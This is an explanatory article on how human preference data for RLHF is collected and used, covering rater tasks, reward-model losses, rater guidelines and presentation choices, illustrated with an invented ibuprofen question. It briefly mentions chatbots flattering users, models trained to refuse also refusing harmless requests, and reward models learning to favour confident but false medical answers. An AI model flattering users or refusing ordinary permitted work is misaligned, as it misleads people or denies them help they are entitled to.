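# Ranking and rewriting model responses: how human preference data is made and how rater disagreement affects reward models

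## What does a preference rater do, and what becomes of the judgement?

Companies that build chatbots pay preference raters to judge a language model's output. The rater reads a prompt and two or more candidate responses, then decides which response is better. Each decision becomes one entry in a dataset used to train the next version of the model. The method for training on these decisions is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games, and later applied it to text.

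Preference data is needed because a language model starts out as a predictor of the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the internet. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, point out that predicting web text is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A developer can narrow the gap by having people write good responses for the model to imitate. But Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), also at OpenAI, had already described two weaknesses of this approach in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Training by imitation treats a grave error, such as an invented fact, the same as a trivial one, such as the wrong synonym, and it pushes the model to copy poor examples along with good ones. Stiennon and colleagues instead asked people which of two summaries was better,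 trained a second model to predict the answer, and used that model to train the first.

### One question, two responses

The following example is invented. A user asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets.

Response A has four confident paragraphs. It opens with the unqualified claim that ibuprofen at the ordinary dose is safe with any blood-pressure medicine, because one drug acts on pain and the other on the blood vessels. The rest is mostly sound, with advice to take the tablets with food if they upset the stomach and to ask a pharmacist before adding naproxen.

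Response B has three sentences. The first is a warning that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, weaken some blood-pressure medicines and, combined with certain of them, harm the kidneys. The second is a question about which tablets the user takes, and the third is advice to check with a pharmacist or doctor before the first dose.

Medical guidance supports B. The NHS's ibuprofen advice, *Cautions with other medicines*, tells anyone taking medicines for high blood pressure to speak to their doctor before starting it. The FDA's *Ibuprofen Drug Facts Label* tells people to ask a doctor first if they have high blood pressure or kidney disease, or have taken a diuretic (a drug that makes the body pass more water). B's question about the tablets is also a good one, because the NHS's lists of drugs to report to a doctor differ between blood-pressure medicines. *Taking ramipril with other medicines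 and herbal supplements* includes ibuprofen, but the list for amlodipine, another blood-pressure drug, in the NHS's *Cautions with other medicines* does not. That omission does not mean the combination is safe, and the general warning about ibuprofen still applies.

The kidney risk also depends on the tablets. In *Drug-specific risks of acute kidney injury associated with triple whammy therapy*, Kunitsu, Abe and colleagues (2026) studied insurance claims for 92,880 Japanese patients and found the greatest risk of acute kidney injury when patients took a diuretic with an anti-inflammatory from the same family as ibuprofen. Adding a drug of the same type as ramipril did not significantly increase the risk further. The patients' median age was 79, and the study excluded as-needed prescriptions, so it is a poor guide to the risk from taking one tablet for a headache.

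"Can weaken" is about as strong as B's wording should get, because the sources disagree. *Cardio-Rheumatology Insights Into Hypertension*, a 2024 review, reports that calcium channel blockers, the class that includes amlodipine, are not weakened. *Assessing the Effects of Non-steroidal Anti-inflammatory Drugs on Antihypertensive Drug Therapy* reports that they are. *The Effects of Pain and Analgesic Medications on Blood Pressure*, a 2022 review, cites a meta-analysis in which ibuprofen had a negligible effect on blood pressure.

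This is a lot to ask of someone comparing two pieces of text. A rater who doesn't look anything up sees one response that appears thorough and another that is brief and asks a question. The rater also didn't write the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues, who drew most of their prompts from OpenAI's customers, acknowledge that a rater may misread what a prompt's author intended. They asked raters to infer the intention as best they could and to skip a task that was very unclear.

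### Four kinds of work

In the simplest task, the rater reads two responses and marks one as better. Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons, all between summaries of Reddit posts.

A rater may instead rank several responses from best to worst. Each ranking can be split into choices between two responses, so a ranking of four gives six choices. Ouyang and colleagues showed raters between four and nine responses at a time.

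In scoring, the rater instead gives each response its own mark. Both OpenAI teams used scales from 1 to 7 to evaluate their finished models. Stiennon and colleagues asked for separate marks for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, and Ouyang and colleagues added yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response contained invented facts or gave harmful advice. For the ibuprofen question, a careful rater might give A a 3, with a yes for harmful advice, and B a 6. These marks give information that a choice alone omits, but they depend on how each person uses the scale. One rater's 5 may be another's 6 even when both would put B ahead of A. People also find comparisons easier to make than ratings, according to Zhao (2026) in *Preference Annotation and RLHF in Practice*, a lecture at Brandeis University.

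Rewriting is the most demanding task for the rater, who edits a response until it is better than the original. Here the rater might replace A's opening claim with B's warning and question, and keep the advice about food and naproxen. The edited text is a new response that no model produced, and it can itself be used as training data. Ouyang and colleagues' raters also wrote responses from scratch, which is a different task from rewriting. Those responses, known as demonstrations, were used as examples for the model to imitate.

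### From a choice to a preference pair

If the rater chooses B, the dataset entry contains the user's question, response B labelled "chosen", and response A labelled "rejected". This is a preference pair. Zhao describes the format as a de facto standard, which spread with HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic that has no ties or scores.

The entry does not include the rater's reasons. A rater who noticed the false claim in A and a rater who dislikes long responses leave identical entries. A rater who found A more informative leaves an entry with the two labels swapped, and the format does not show which rater was better informed. The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two raters choose the same response. It was 72.6 percent among the raters who produced training data for Ouyang and colleagues.

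### From a preference pair to a score

A reward model is a language model with a different last layer. Stiennon and colleagues began with a copy of their fine-tuned model and attached a layer that outputs one number where the original would output probabilities for the next token. The reward model takes in the prompt and a single response, and the number that comes out is the response's score, written r. At the start the scores are meaningless, because the weights of the new layer are random. Training on preference pairs gives them a meaning, by way of a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

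P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. If a partly trained reward model gives A a score of 0.4 and B a score of 1.6 (both figures invented), the difference is −1.2 and sigmoid(−1.2) is about 0.23. The model therefore predicts that a rater will prefer A 23 percent of the time and B 77 percent.

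The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 100.4 and 101.6 would yield the same prediction as 0.4 and 1.6, so a score of 1.6 is meaningful only in comparison with another score. Both OpenAI teams therefore chose a zero point, shifting all scores so that text written by people averaged 0.

The reward model learns by reducing a loss, a number that is large when the prediction fits the rater's choice badly:

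loss = −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With the same scores, a rater who chose B produces a loss of −ln 0.77, about 0.26. A rater who chose A produces −ln 0.23, about 1.46. Training adjusts the model's internal weights so as to lower the average loss over all pairs. The first of these labels widens the gap between B and A a little. The second narrows it, and with more force: the slope of the loss with respect to the score difference equals, in size, the probability that the model had assigned to the other outcome, which is 0.23 in the first case and 0.77 in the second. An unexpected label thus pulls on the scores more than three times as hard as an expected one, whether it came from a careless rater or from a pharmacist. (Where the pairs come from one ranking, Ouyang and colleagues average the loss over all of them and process them together. When they shuffled such pairs into the dataset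 as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it fitted its training examples at the expense of new ones.)

Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models trained in this way predict people's choices. They divided their raters into five groups, trained on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4 percent of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6 percent of the time. Some of what the models learned therefore carries over to other raters, at least among people the same company had hired for the same project.

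### From a score to a language model

In the last stage, the language model generates responses to many thousands of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. This process could drift towards strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty from the score. In the version of Stiennon and colleagues, the full reward for a response y to a prompt x is r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], where r(x, y) is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the response, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the model assigned to it at the start of this stage, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A response that has become much more probable therefore needs a higher score to offset its larger penalty. Stiennon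 and colleagues say the penalty keeps the model from collapsing into a single way of responding and keeps its responses similar to those on which the reward model was trained.

No rater reads the model's responses during reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for demonstrations, 33,000 for comparisons and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, and the last group had no human labels. The reward model was trained on the judgements of about 40 contractors. If many of them had preferred responses like A, the reward model would have scored confident, detailed medical answers highly, and the language model would have learned to produce more of them, even for drug questions that no rater had seen. A developer can collect new comparisons of the improved model's responses and repeat the cycle, though most of the comparisons in this project came from models that had not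 yet been through reinforcement learning.

The method worked by the raters' own standard. They preferred the responses of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no such training. Other raters, who had contributed nothing to the training data, preferred the trained models at about the same rate. Both results measure preference, and Ouyang and colleagues say the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of the raters and researchers involved, which they distinguish from any broader notion of human values.

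Some methods do not use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, as Zhao explains, trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected responses.

### Human preferences in 2026

In the 2022 work, the score in the reinforcement-learning stage came only from human comparisons. Reward has since come from two other sources as well. One is an AI rater, a language model that compares responses in place of a person. The other is a program that gives a checkable reward, for example by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running code against tests.

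Recent documents from developers still mention people, but only briefly. Microsoft AI's (2026) report on MAI-Thinking-1 describes reinforcement learning that combines task-specific feedback, which could include automatic checks, with human preference and safety signals. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* refers to "human and synthetic reward signals". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions preference data used during reinforcement learning, which could equally describe choices made by people or by AI raters. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 mentions data that "human trainers" provide or generate, but does not specify what the trainers do.

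These statements show that at least one large developer, Microsoft, still used human preferences as a reward signal in 2026, and that SpaceXAI very probably did too. They give no proportions, so they neither confirm nor refute the common suspicion that people now supply only a small part of the signal. Checkable rewards suit tasks with an answer that a program can verify. A program could perhaps catch the false claim in response A if someone had written the right test beforehand. It would be less able to choose between a reply that asks about the tablets and an equally accurate one that lists every class of blood-pressure drug, because that choice depends on which reply the person asking would find more useful.

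## What do rater guidelines tell people to prefer?

Rater guidelines are written instructions on what raters should prefer and how to resolve conflicts between criteria. People have different ideas of what makes a response "more useful", so a developer has to decide how precisely to define it before rating starts. Some developers define and rank every criterion, while others ask little more than which response the rater would like to receive.

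### InstructGPT's three criteria

Ouyang and colleagues' paper on their trained model, InstructGPT, includes a long excerpt from the guidelines for its final evaluations. Raters had to judge whether responses were helpful, truthful and harmless.

A helpful response followed the user's intention and helped with the task. It answered the question the user meant to ask, even if it was poorly worded, and asked for clarification if the instruction was too confusing. Rambling and invented context counted against a response. For example, if a user wanted a polite reply to an email, the response shouldn't make up a prior engagement.

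The guidelines defined a truthful response as one that was accurate and didn't mislead. A summary could not contain details that weren't in the original text. If a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the response had to reject the false premise rather than say "It's not totally clear."

As well as abuse and violence, harmlessness covered physical, psychological and social harm to people, damage to equipment, property or the environment, and harm to institutions that people depend on. It also covered bad real-world advice, so a false claim about a medicine could count against a response as both untruthful and harmful.

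For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness came before helpfulness. A more helpful response could beat a more truthful or harmless one only if it met three conditions:

- it was much more helpful than the other response;
- it was only slightly less truthful or harmless;
- the task did not seem to fall in a high-stakes domain, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

Suppose a user asks for party games for a group of eight-year-olds. One response explains ten good games but gets the origin of one wrong, while the other names two games and makes no mistakes. The first response meets all three conditions, so raters should prefer it. If the user had asked for help with a loan application, a response that was similarly more helpful but less accurate would have failed the third condition.

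When two responses were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, the rater had to give a lower rank to the one more likely to harm the people the task would affect most. If the task didn't make clear which one that was, the rater marked a tie. For borderline cases, Ouyang and colleagues suggested asking which response the rater would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

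Even guidelines this detailed leave a lot to the rater's judgment. They don't define thresholds for "much more helpful" or "slightly less truthful", and their list of high-stakes domains ends in "etc." Two raters could follow every step, disagree about whether an error is slight, and so give opposite labels.

### The opposite order in training

When the same project collected its training data, Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to do the opposite and put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. They changed the order for the final evaluations because truthfulness and harmlessness were what they "really care about". Raters therefore judged the finished language model under a different rule from the one used to label the reward model's training data.

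The reversal happened because putting harmlessness first in training would have meant deciding which requests the model should refuse. Ouyang and colleagues point out that the acceptable level of risk differs between applications, and that a model trained to refuse may also refuse harmless requests. They left these decisions to future work.

It is hard to say how much harm the mismatch did. On tasks where a response should use only information from the prompt, such as summarising an article, InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. So a model can become more truthful even when its raters put helpfulness first. But the human-written demonstrations may have contributed to this gain, and there is no reward model trained under the other order of priorities to compare with. Made-up information in these tasks is also some of the easiest for a rater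 to catch, because the source text is on the screen, whereas recognising a false claim about a drug takes outside knowledge.

Ouyang and colleagues also revised their guidelines on harm during the project. Raters at first marked whether a response was "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. For example, a toxic sentence does harm in a customer-service chat but might help a developer train a toxicity filter. Raters instead answered narrower questions, such as whether the response contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. These are easier to answer from the text alone, but they cover less than the original question did.

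Revising guidelines can also leave inconsistencies in them. In a separate task, raters judged how toxic and how plausible a model's continuation of a sentence was. The guidelines told them to rank the less toxic text first when both continuations were plausible, and defined "plausible" as a continuity score of 2. But on the scale printed just above, 1 means not at all plausible and 4 means somewhat plausible. The task's introduction mentions a scale from 0 to 2, so the rule is probably left over from an earlier version. Raters could no doubt guess what it meant. All 19 who answered a satisfaction survey at OpenAI agreed that their instructions had made the task clear, 11 of them strongly, but a rater can feel sure about the task and still interpret a criterion differently from a colleague.

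### Instructions that leave it to the rater

*Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) is only about a page long. Raters read a prompt and two responses, then move a slider from 1 (response A is much better) to 8 (response B is much better). They judge helpfulness, which Lambert defines as whatever the rater personally finds more useful.

The guidelines tell raters to watch for responses that only promise to do what the user asked, responses that turn into an imaginary conversation between an AI and a human, and text that breaks off in the middle. They don't define "truthful" or "harmless", and they give no rule about which matters more.

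Lambert says he drew partly on the public InstructGPT guidelines. His instructions consist almost entirely of a question close to the one Ouyang and colleagues kept for borderline cases, about which response the rater would rather receive. In the longer InstructGPT guidelines, raters use that question after applying the definitions and the three conditions.

Anthropic also deliberately kept its instructions short when it collected the HH-RLHF data in 2022. It let raters apply their own ideas of what was helpful or harmful, and it collected the two kinds of judgement in separate tasks so that raters didn't have to weigh one against the other. In one task, raters asked the model for help and picked the more helpful response. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The developer still has to resolve the conflict between the two criteria when deciding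 how to combine the two sets of labels.

Some research questions require open-ended instructions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studies whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. Participants chose the response they would prefer to receive, and the instructions deliberately did not present more personalisation as better. If participants had been told to reward personalised responses, the labels would have measured how well they followed instructions.

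### Project Lily

OpenAI's more recent guidelines became public through a leak. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media, describes instruction guides for hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and judge possible responses. One guide defines an excellent response as one that shows an understanding of the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and has a "clear, natural and appropriately warm" style.

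A rater reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several responses. Unlike a plain preference pair, the summaries could show whether two raters who disagree understood the request differently, or understood it the same way but wanted different things from the response.

Other outlets give more detail, all relying on Cox's investigation. According to Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, the rater compares four responses and identifies at least three points on which they match or depart from the model's expected behaviour. The rater then scores each response from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve). IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* reports style targets that include fewer emojis, less "AI-speak" and more restrained, professional language.

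Raters also look for flattery and for signs that the model is posing as a person. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, ChatGPT may say that it found some information, but it may not open a sentence with "as a chef, I like to" or claim to know what an experience is like. Some users enjoy flattery, and some raters may too, so a developer that wants less of it has to ask raters to mark down something they might like, which Lambert's instruction can't do.

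Project Lily's guidelines include accuracy in their definition of an excellent response, but Tom's Hardware reports that raters don't grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. Punto Informatico reports that medical, legal and financial answers without sources get closer attention. The two accounts are compatible if raters mostly check whether sources are present and someone else checks whether the claims are true. On these accounts, a missing citation matters more in Project Lily when the topic is medical, whereas the InstructGPT evaluations required raters to put accuracy before helpfulness on medical topics.

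One rater complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. This is one person's account, but the 2022 toxicity instructions make it easy to believe.

### Behaviour documents as instructions

OpenAI also publishes a general description of how its models should behave, the *Model Spec*. In the first draft (2024), OpenAI said it intended to use the document as guidelines for the researchers and raters who create RLHF data, and *Introducing the Model Spec* repeats this. OpenAI had not yet used the document in that form, but it had based parts of the text on its existing RLHF documentation. So at least some of OpenAI's RLHF instructions went into the Model Spec, but the evidence that the Model Spec then became instructions for raters is weaker. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists the intended readers as OpenAI employees, users, developers, researchers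 and policymakers, but not raters. The points of "expected behaviour" in Project Lily could come from the Model Spec or from a separate internal guide.

OpenAI's Model Spec is still relevant to rating because it addresses a problem that anyone writing rater guidelines also faces. The 2024 draft says that broad objectives, such as assisting the user, provide only a "partial order on preferences", meaning that they settle which of two actions is better only in clear-cut cases. The draft therefore adds firm rules for high-stakes situations and, for other conflicts, defaults that users and developers can override.

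By 2026, OpenAI was also using decision rubrics, which are lists of considerations to weigh, and short examples that pair a compliant response with a violation. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant response sets out a plan, and the violation begins by asking the user to justify the business ethically. Such an example is much like a preference pair with the reason attached. OpenAI also has a test for whether a rule has enough substance, which is that one reader should be able to apply it to a realistic prompt and write an answer that a second reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule. Raters using a guideline that passed this test would usually agree, at least on cases that aren't borderline.

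### The ibuprofen pair under two sets of guidelines

The pair from the previous section shows how much the choice of guidelines can matter. The long response A wrongly calls ibuprofen safe with any blood-pressure medicine, while the short response B warns of the risk and asks about the tablets. The table gives the verdict each rule seems to require. These verdicts are interpretations of the guidelines, not labels from actual raters.

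| Guidelines | Rater knows that A's claim is false | Rater believes A's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, final evaluation | B | Probably A |
| Ouyang and colleagues, training priority | Undetermined | Probably A |
| Lambert | B | Undetermined |

An informed rater who follows the evaluation guidelines would prefer B. The user wants medical advice, so extra helpfulness can't make up for a response being less truthful and more dangerous. A rater who believes A's claim could apply the same rule correctly and still wrongly prefer A, because both responses would seem safe and helpfulness would decide between them. B would get little credit for its question, because the guidelines recommend asking for clarification when an instruction is confusing, and this one is clear but leaves out an important fact.

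The training priority is hard to apply even for a rater with the right information. Ouyang and colleagues do not print the wording they used in training, but suppose that "helpful" meant the same as it did in the evaluations. A false answer doesn't help the user solve the task, which favours B. Yet truthfulness is a separate, lower-ranked criterion, which suggests that raters should judge helpfulness without it, and then A's direct answer and practical tips may win. Reversing the priorities changes the label only if the rater sets truthfulness aside in this way and finds A more helpful.

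Under Lambert's instructions, an informed rater would surely choose B, since a false assurance isn't useful. Lambert asks raters who find a topic unfamiliar to do some light research or skip the task, and a quick search would turn up the NHS's advice. But ibuprofen is a common drug, and an uninformed rater who has taken it for years may not think there is anything to look up. That rater might mark 2 on the slider and would still have followed the instructions, which are to report which answer they personally found more useful. Under the InstructGPT evaluation guidelines, a reviewer could point to the false claim and call the same choice a mistake.

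Because the two responses contradict each other, an attentive rater can tell that one of them must be wrong without knowing which. Telling raters to look up any factual contradiction between responses would probably improve this label more than giving them a longer definition of helpfulness.

The 2024 Model Spec also supports choosing B, but for a different reason. It says that by default, a response to a medical question should give information without giving regulated advice, keep any disclaimer concise and recommend a professional. B fits this well, and a rater can check most of it from the text without knowing about drug interactions. But a response that merely told the user to see a doctor would do nearly as well on the disclaimer and the recommendation. The October 2025 version gives incorrect medication dosages as an example of an execution error, a mistake by a model that understood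 the task (OpenAI, 2025). A's claim is the same sort of error, which the rater still has to spot.

Cox reports that raters on Project Lily sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. If that summary mentioned ramipril, B's question would be unnecessary because the chatbot should already have the answer, and a response that used the information would be better than either A or B.

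### Rating outside one's expertise

A rater who can't judge a claim may be able to research it, pass the task on, or rate the rest of the response. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays a TechCrunch investigation, reports that Google changed its policy on this in December 2024 for raters at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm that evaluates responses from its Gemini models. The earlier guidelines told raters to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. The new ones told them that they "should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". They were to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked expertise in the area. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and required special consent forms.

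One rater objected that skipping was meant to pass the task to someone better qualified. Google replied that raters give useful feedback on style and format as well as content. It said their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but in aggregate help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording should not necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, because raters were to judge only what they understood.

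The reply is reasonable for a form with separate questions about formatting, tone and accuracy, because someone who knows nothing about blood-pressure drugs can still tell whether a response is well organised. It works less well for an overall preference, which combines the parts the rater understood with the parts they didn't. On the ibuprofen pair, a rater who judged only presentation might well choose A. The note about missing expertise would help only if someone used it to discount the rating or send the task to a pharmacist. If Google's account of how it uses the ratings is right, such errors would distort its measurements of Gemini more than Gemini's training.

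### Detailed rules or open-ended preference?

The best argument for detailed rules is that they can contain knowledge that individual raters lack. A rater doesn't have to know how often medical errors cause harm if the guidelines already treat medicine as a high-stakes domain. Written rules also let people debate a developer's choices. OpenAI argues that if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", nobody could debate when the model should refuse, because that decision would be left to the model. The decision would be no easier to debate if raters were given the same rule, because it would be spread over thousands of individual judgements.

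Detailed rules can make labels harder to interpret. A rater who marks down a warm, chatty response because the Project Lily guidelines call for restraint is reporting OpenAI's preference, and perhaps not their own or the user's. Frequent changes to the guidelines make this worse. A bare preference pair doesn't record which version was in force, so a reward model trained on labels from several versions learns a mixture of policies that no one chose.

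Rules also can't cover everything. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) classifies the reasons raters disagree. These include prompts with more than one valid interpretation and differences over length, format, technical depth and refusals. A developer could write a rule for length, but a rule that three sentences are better than four paragraphs would be wrong for many users. It is better to leave some of these choices open and record the disagreement.

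Neither Ouyang and colleagues nor *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for how well models follow instructions, reports a direct test of whether more detailed guidelines make raters agree more often. Such a test would give the same pairs to two similar groups of raters, one with a single question such as Lambert's and the other with definitions, priorities and worked examples. *HREF* took guidelines from an earlier project, adjusted the checklist, and added two example annotations and the option of a tie. It made these changes together and did not collect labels under the old version for comparison, so its agreement figures can't show what effect any of the changes had.

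Comparing agreement between projects won't answer the question either, because the prompts, responses and raters all differ. Agreement varied even within the InstructGPT project. Raters who had contributed no training data had not taken the screening test, yet they agreed with one another 77.3 percent of the time, nearly five percentage points more than the raters who had produced the training data.

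A proper test would also need to measure whether the labels were right. If guidelines told raters to always choose the longer response, raters would agree almost perfectly, and all of them would choose A in the ibuprofen pair.

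## How should a comparison be put to a rater?

Two developers who use the same rater guidelines can still get different labels if they present comparisons differently. Each has to decide how many responses to show at once, which responses to compare and what answers raters can give. Developers have made many of these decisions for practical reasons such as speed, and researchers have tested only some of them.

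### Two responses or nine

Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank up to nine responses at once to collect comparisons quickly. Ranking K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so ranking nine gives 36.

Those 36 pairs contain much less information than 36 separate judgements would. A rater who has put B above A and A above C has already decided between B and C, and 19 well-chosen comparisons are always enough to sort nine responses. If the rater misunderstood the prompt, or wrongly believes that ibuprofen is safe with any blood-pressure medicine, many of the 36 labels may also be wrong for the same reason.

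This overlap explains why shuffling such pairs made the reward model overfit. In a ranking of nine, each response belongs to eight pairs, so a single pass through the data could update the model's weights eight times on the same text. The reward models already tended to overfit after one pass, and shuffling had much the same effect as extra passes. A model trained repeatedly on the same text can lower its loss by memorising that raters usually prefer it, without learning what makes it better.

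The solution was to average the loss over all the pairs from one prompt and treat them as a single element of a batch, the group of examples from which training calculates one adjustment. All 36 differences then contribute to the same adjustment, so the model doesn't train on the same response several times in a row. Averaging also stops a ranking of nine from counting six times as much as a ranking of four. The method takes less computing too, because the model processes each response once and the nine scores supply all 36 differences. Ouyang and colleagues report much better accuracy on held-out data. But the method only stops training from counting overlapping pairs as independent evidence, and all 36 pairs still come from one person's judgment of the responses to one prompt.

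*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, explains that Meta showed raters two responses at a time, mainly to cover as wide a range of prompts as possible. A rater who isn't reading nine responses to one prompt can move on to another sooner. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons this way. The raters also wrote the prompts, so they knew what they had meant to ask, although people writing prompts for a rating job may not ask what ordinary users would.

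Longer responses strengthen the case for pairs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) describes a dataset in which the average response is about 1,700 characters. A rater ranking nine such responses would have to read more than 15,000 characters, plus the preceding conversation, and remember the second response well enough to place the eighth.

### Recording how much better

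If raters only choose the better response, a narrow win and an overwhelming one get the same label. Meta therefore asked its raters to choose a response and then say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". NVIDIA's raters used a six-point scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with a separate option for when neither response was valid.

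To use this preference strength, Meta added a margin, m, to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

The margin is larger when the rater reported a clearer difference, so the chosen response has to lead by more before the loss becomes small. In the ibuprofen example, the invented scores were 1.6 for B and 0.4 for A. If the rater chose B, the loss without a margin is about 0.26. A rating of "slightly better" with a margin of 1 would raise the loss to about 0.60. A rating of "much better" with a margin of 3 would raise it to about 1.95, and training would push the two scores apart almost four times as hard as with no margin.

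*Llama 2* reports that the margin made Meta's helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs with a clear difference. NVIDIA researchers found no such gain on average. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained reward models on the same 6,766 pairs with different losses and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts that each have a better and a worse response. The ordinary loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5 percent. A third version, in which preference strength multiplies the loss, scored 92.7:

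loss = −m × ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The multiplied loss counts a "much better" pair three times as much as a "slightly better" one. It doesn't require any particular gap between the scores, and its gradient shrinks once the model confidently ranks the pair correctly. When B already leads A by 3 points, a loss with a margin of 3 still has a gradient of size 0.5, while the multiplied loss has one of about 0.14.

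An advantage of 1.2 points is modest and may not lead to a better language model. When Wang and colleagues used the three losses in direct preference optimisation, the models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a benchmark in which an AI rater judges responses to difficult prompts. The uncertainty on each score was around 3 points. NVIDIA also stopped using RewardBench in its later work on HelpSteer3-Preference, partly because differences in formatting revealed some of the correct answers. The evidence that preference strength helps is promising but limited.

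The steps may also mean different things to different raters. In the general, science and coding parts of HelpSteer3-Preference, labels cluster around "better" for one response or the other, while in the multilingual part they cluster around no difference. Scale AI managed the raters for the first three parts, and Translated managed the multilingual raters. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the responses differed less. If rater training explains the difference, a reward model trained with a loss based on preference strength will learn partly from how each company trains its raters.

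A possible way to avoid this is to stop asking raters how strong their preference is. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) propose showing a rater two preference pairs and asking which has the clearer winner. In training, the score gap in the weaker pair becomes the margin for the stronger one. The rater no longer has to decide what "slightly" means, but has to consider four responses, often to two different prompts.

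In the researchers' main experiment, the method beat training with margins taken directly from scores. They derived the answers to the question from those same scores, which AI raters had produced, so the result doesn't show that people would find the question easier. The improvement must have come from how the training used the answers, since they added no information to the scores. The researchers also left out comparisons where the two gaps differed by less than one point, which people would find hardest.

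### Ties and forced choices

Neither Meta nor NVIDIA let raters call two responses equally good. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA wanted to discourage noncommittal ratings and make raters look harder for small differences.

Raters use a tie option when they have one. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), the combined verdict of three raters was "equal" for 30.9 percent of 500 pairs. The researchers dropped ties before training their reward model on comparisons because the Bradley–Terry loss requires a winner. They could have kept the ties by entering each tied pair twice, once with each response as the winner. The total loss for the two entries is lowest when both responses have the same score, which matches the rater's verdict.

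Forcing a choice doesn't remove ties. HelpSteer2-Preference had three to five raters judge each pair and averaged the three most similar labels. For 22 percent of the pairs, the average rounded to zero, usually because raters had slightly preferred different responses. The researchers left these pairs out of training. They could identify them because they had collected several labels per pair. With only one rater per pair, they couldn't have distinguished a forced guess from a considered choice.

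Meta's "negligibly better / unsure" option is a good compromise. The rater still has to pick a response, but the developer knows not to rely much on that choice. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted these choices only 54.7 percent of the time on Meta's own test set, barely better than chance. For a developer who can afford only one label per pair, an option like this (or a tie) is more useful than the extra effort a forced choice might get from the rater.

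The option "Neither response is valid" means something different from a tie. Raters may find two excellent answers as hard to separate as two useless ones, but a developer would only want the model to imitate the excellent ones. NVIDIA removed a pair from HelpSteer3-Preference if even one rater chose this option. Meta handled the problem in its safety data by adding a label for whether each response was safe, which a preference alone would not show. In 35 percent of those comparisons both responses were unsafe, so the "chosen" response was only the less objectionable one.

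### Scores or comparisons

Asking raters to score each response separately would supply the missing information about absolute quality. In principle, the scores would also show which response is better, since a response with a 6 should beat one with a 4. Bansal and colleagues tested whether they do.

The researchers took 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, and recruited 26 raters on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online tasks. Thirteen raters scored individual responses from 1 to 7, and the other thirteen compared pairs, with ties allowed. Four people judged each item, and the analysis used three of their judgments. The researchers then converted the scores into comparisons and checked whether both methods gave the same result. The table shows the percentage of pairs with each combination of results.

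| Result from separate scores | Comparison: equal | Comparison: response 1 | Comparison: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Response 1 | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Response 2 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

The two methods gave the same result for only 40.6 percent of the pairs. In another 45 percent, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, and in 14.2 percent they produced opposite winners. Bansal and colleagues describe both of these groups, close to 60 percent of the pairs, as inconsistent, which makes the conflict sound worse than it is. Still, among pairs where both methods produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time, which is a lot.

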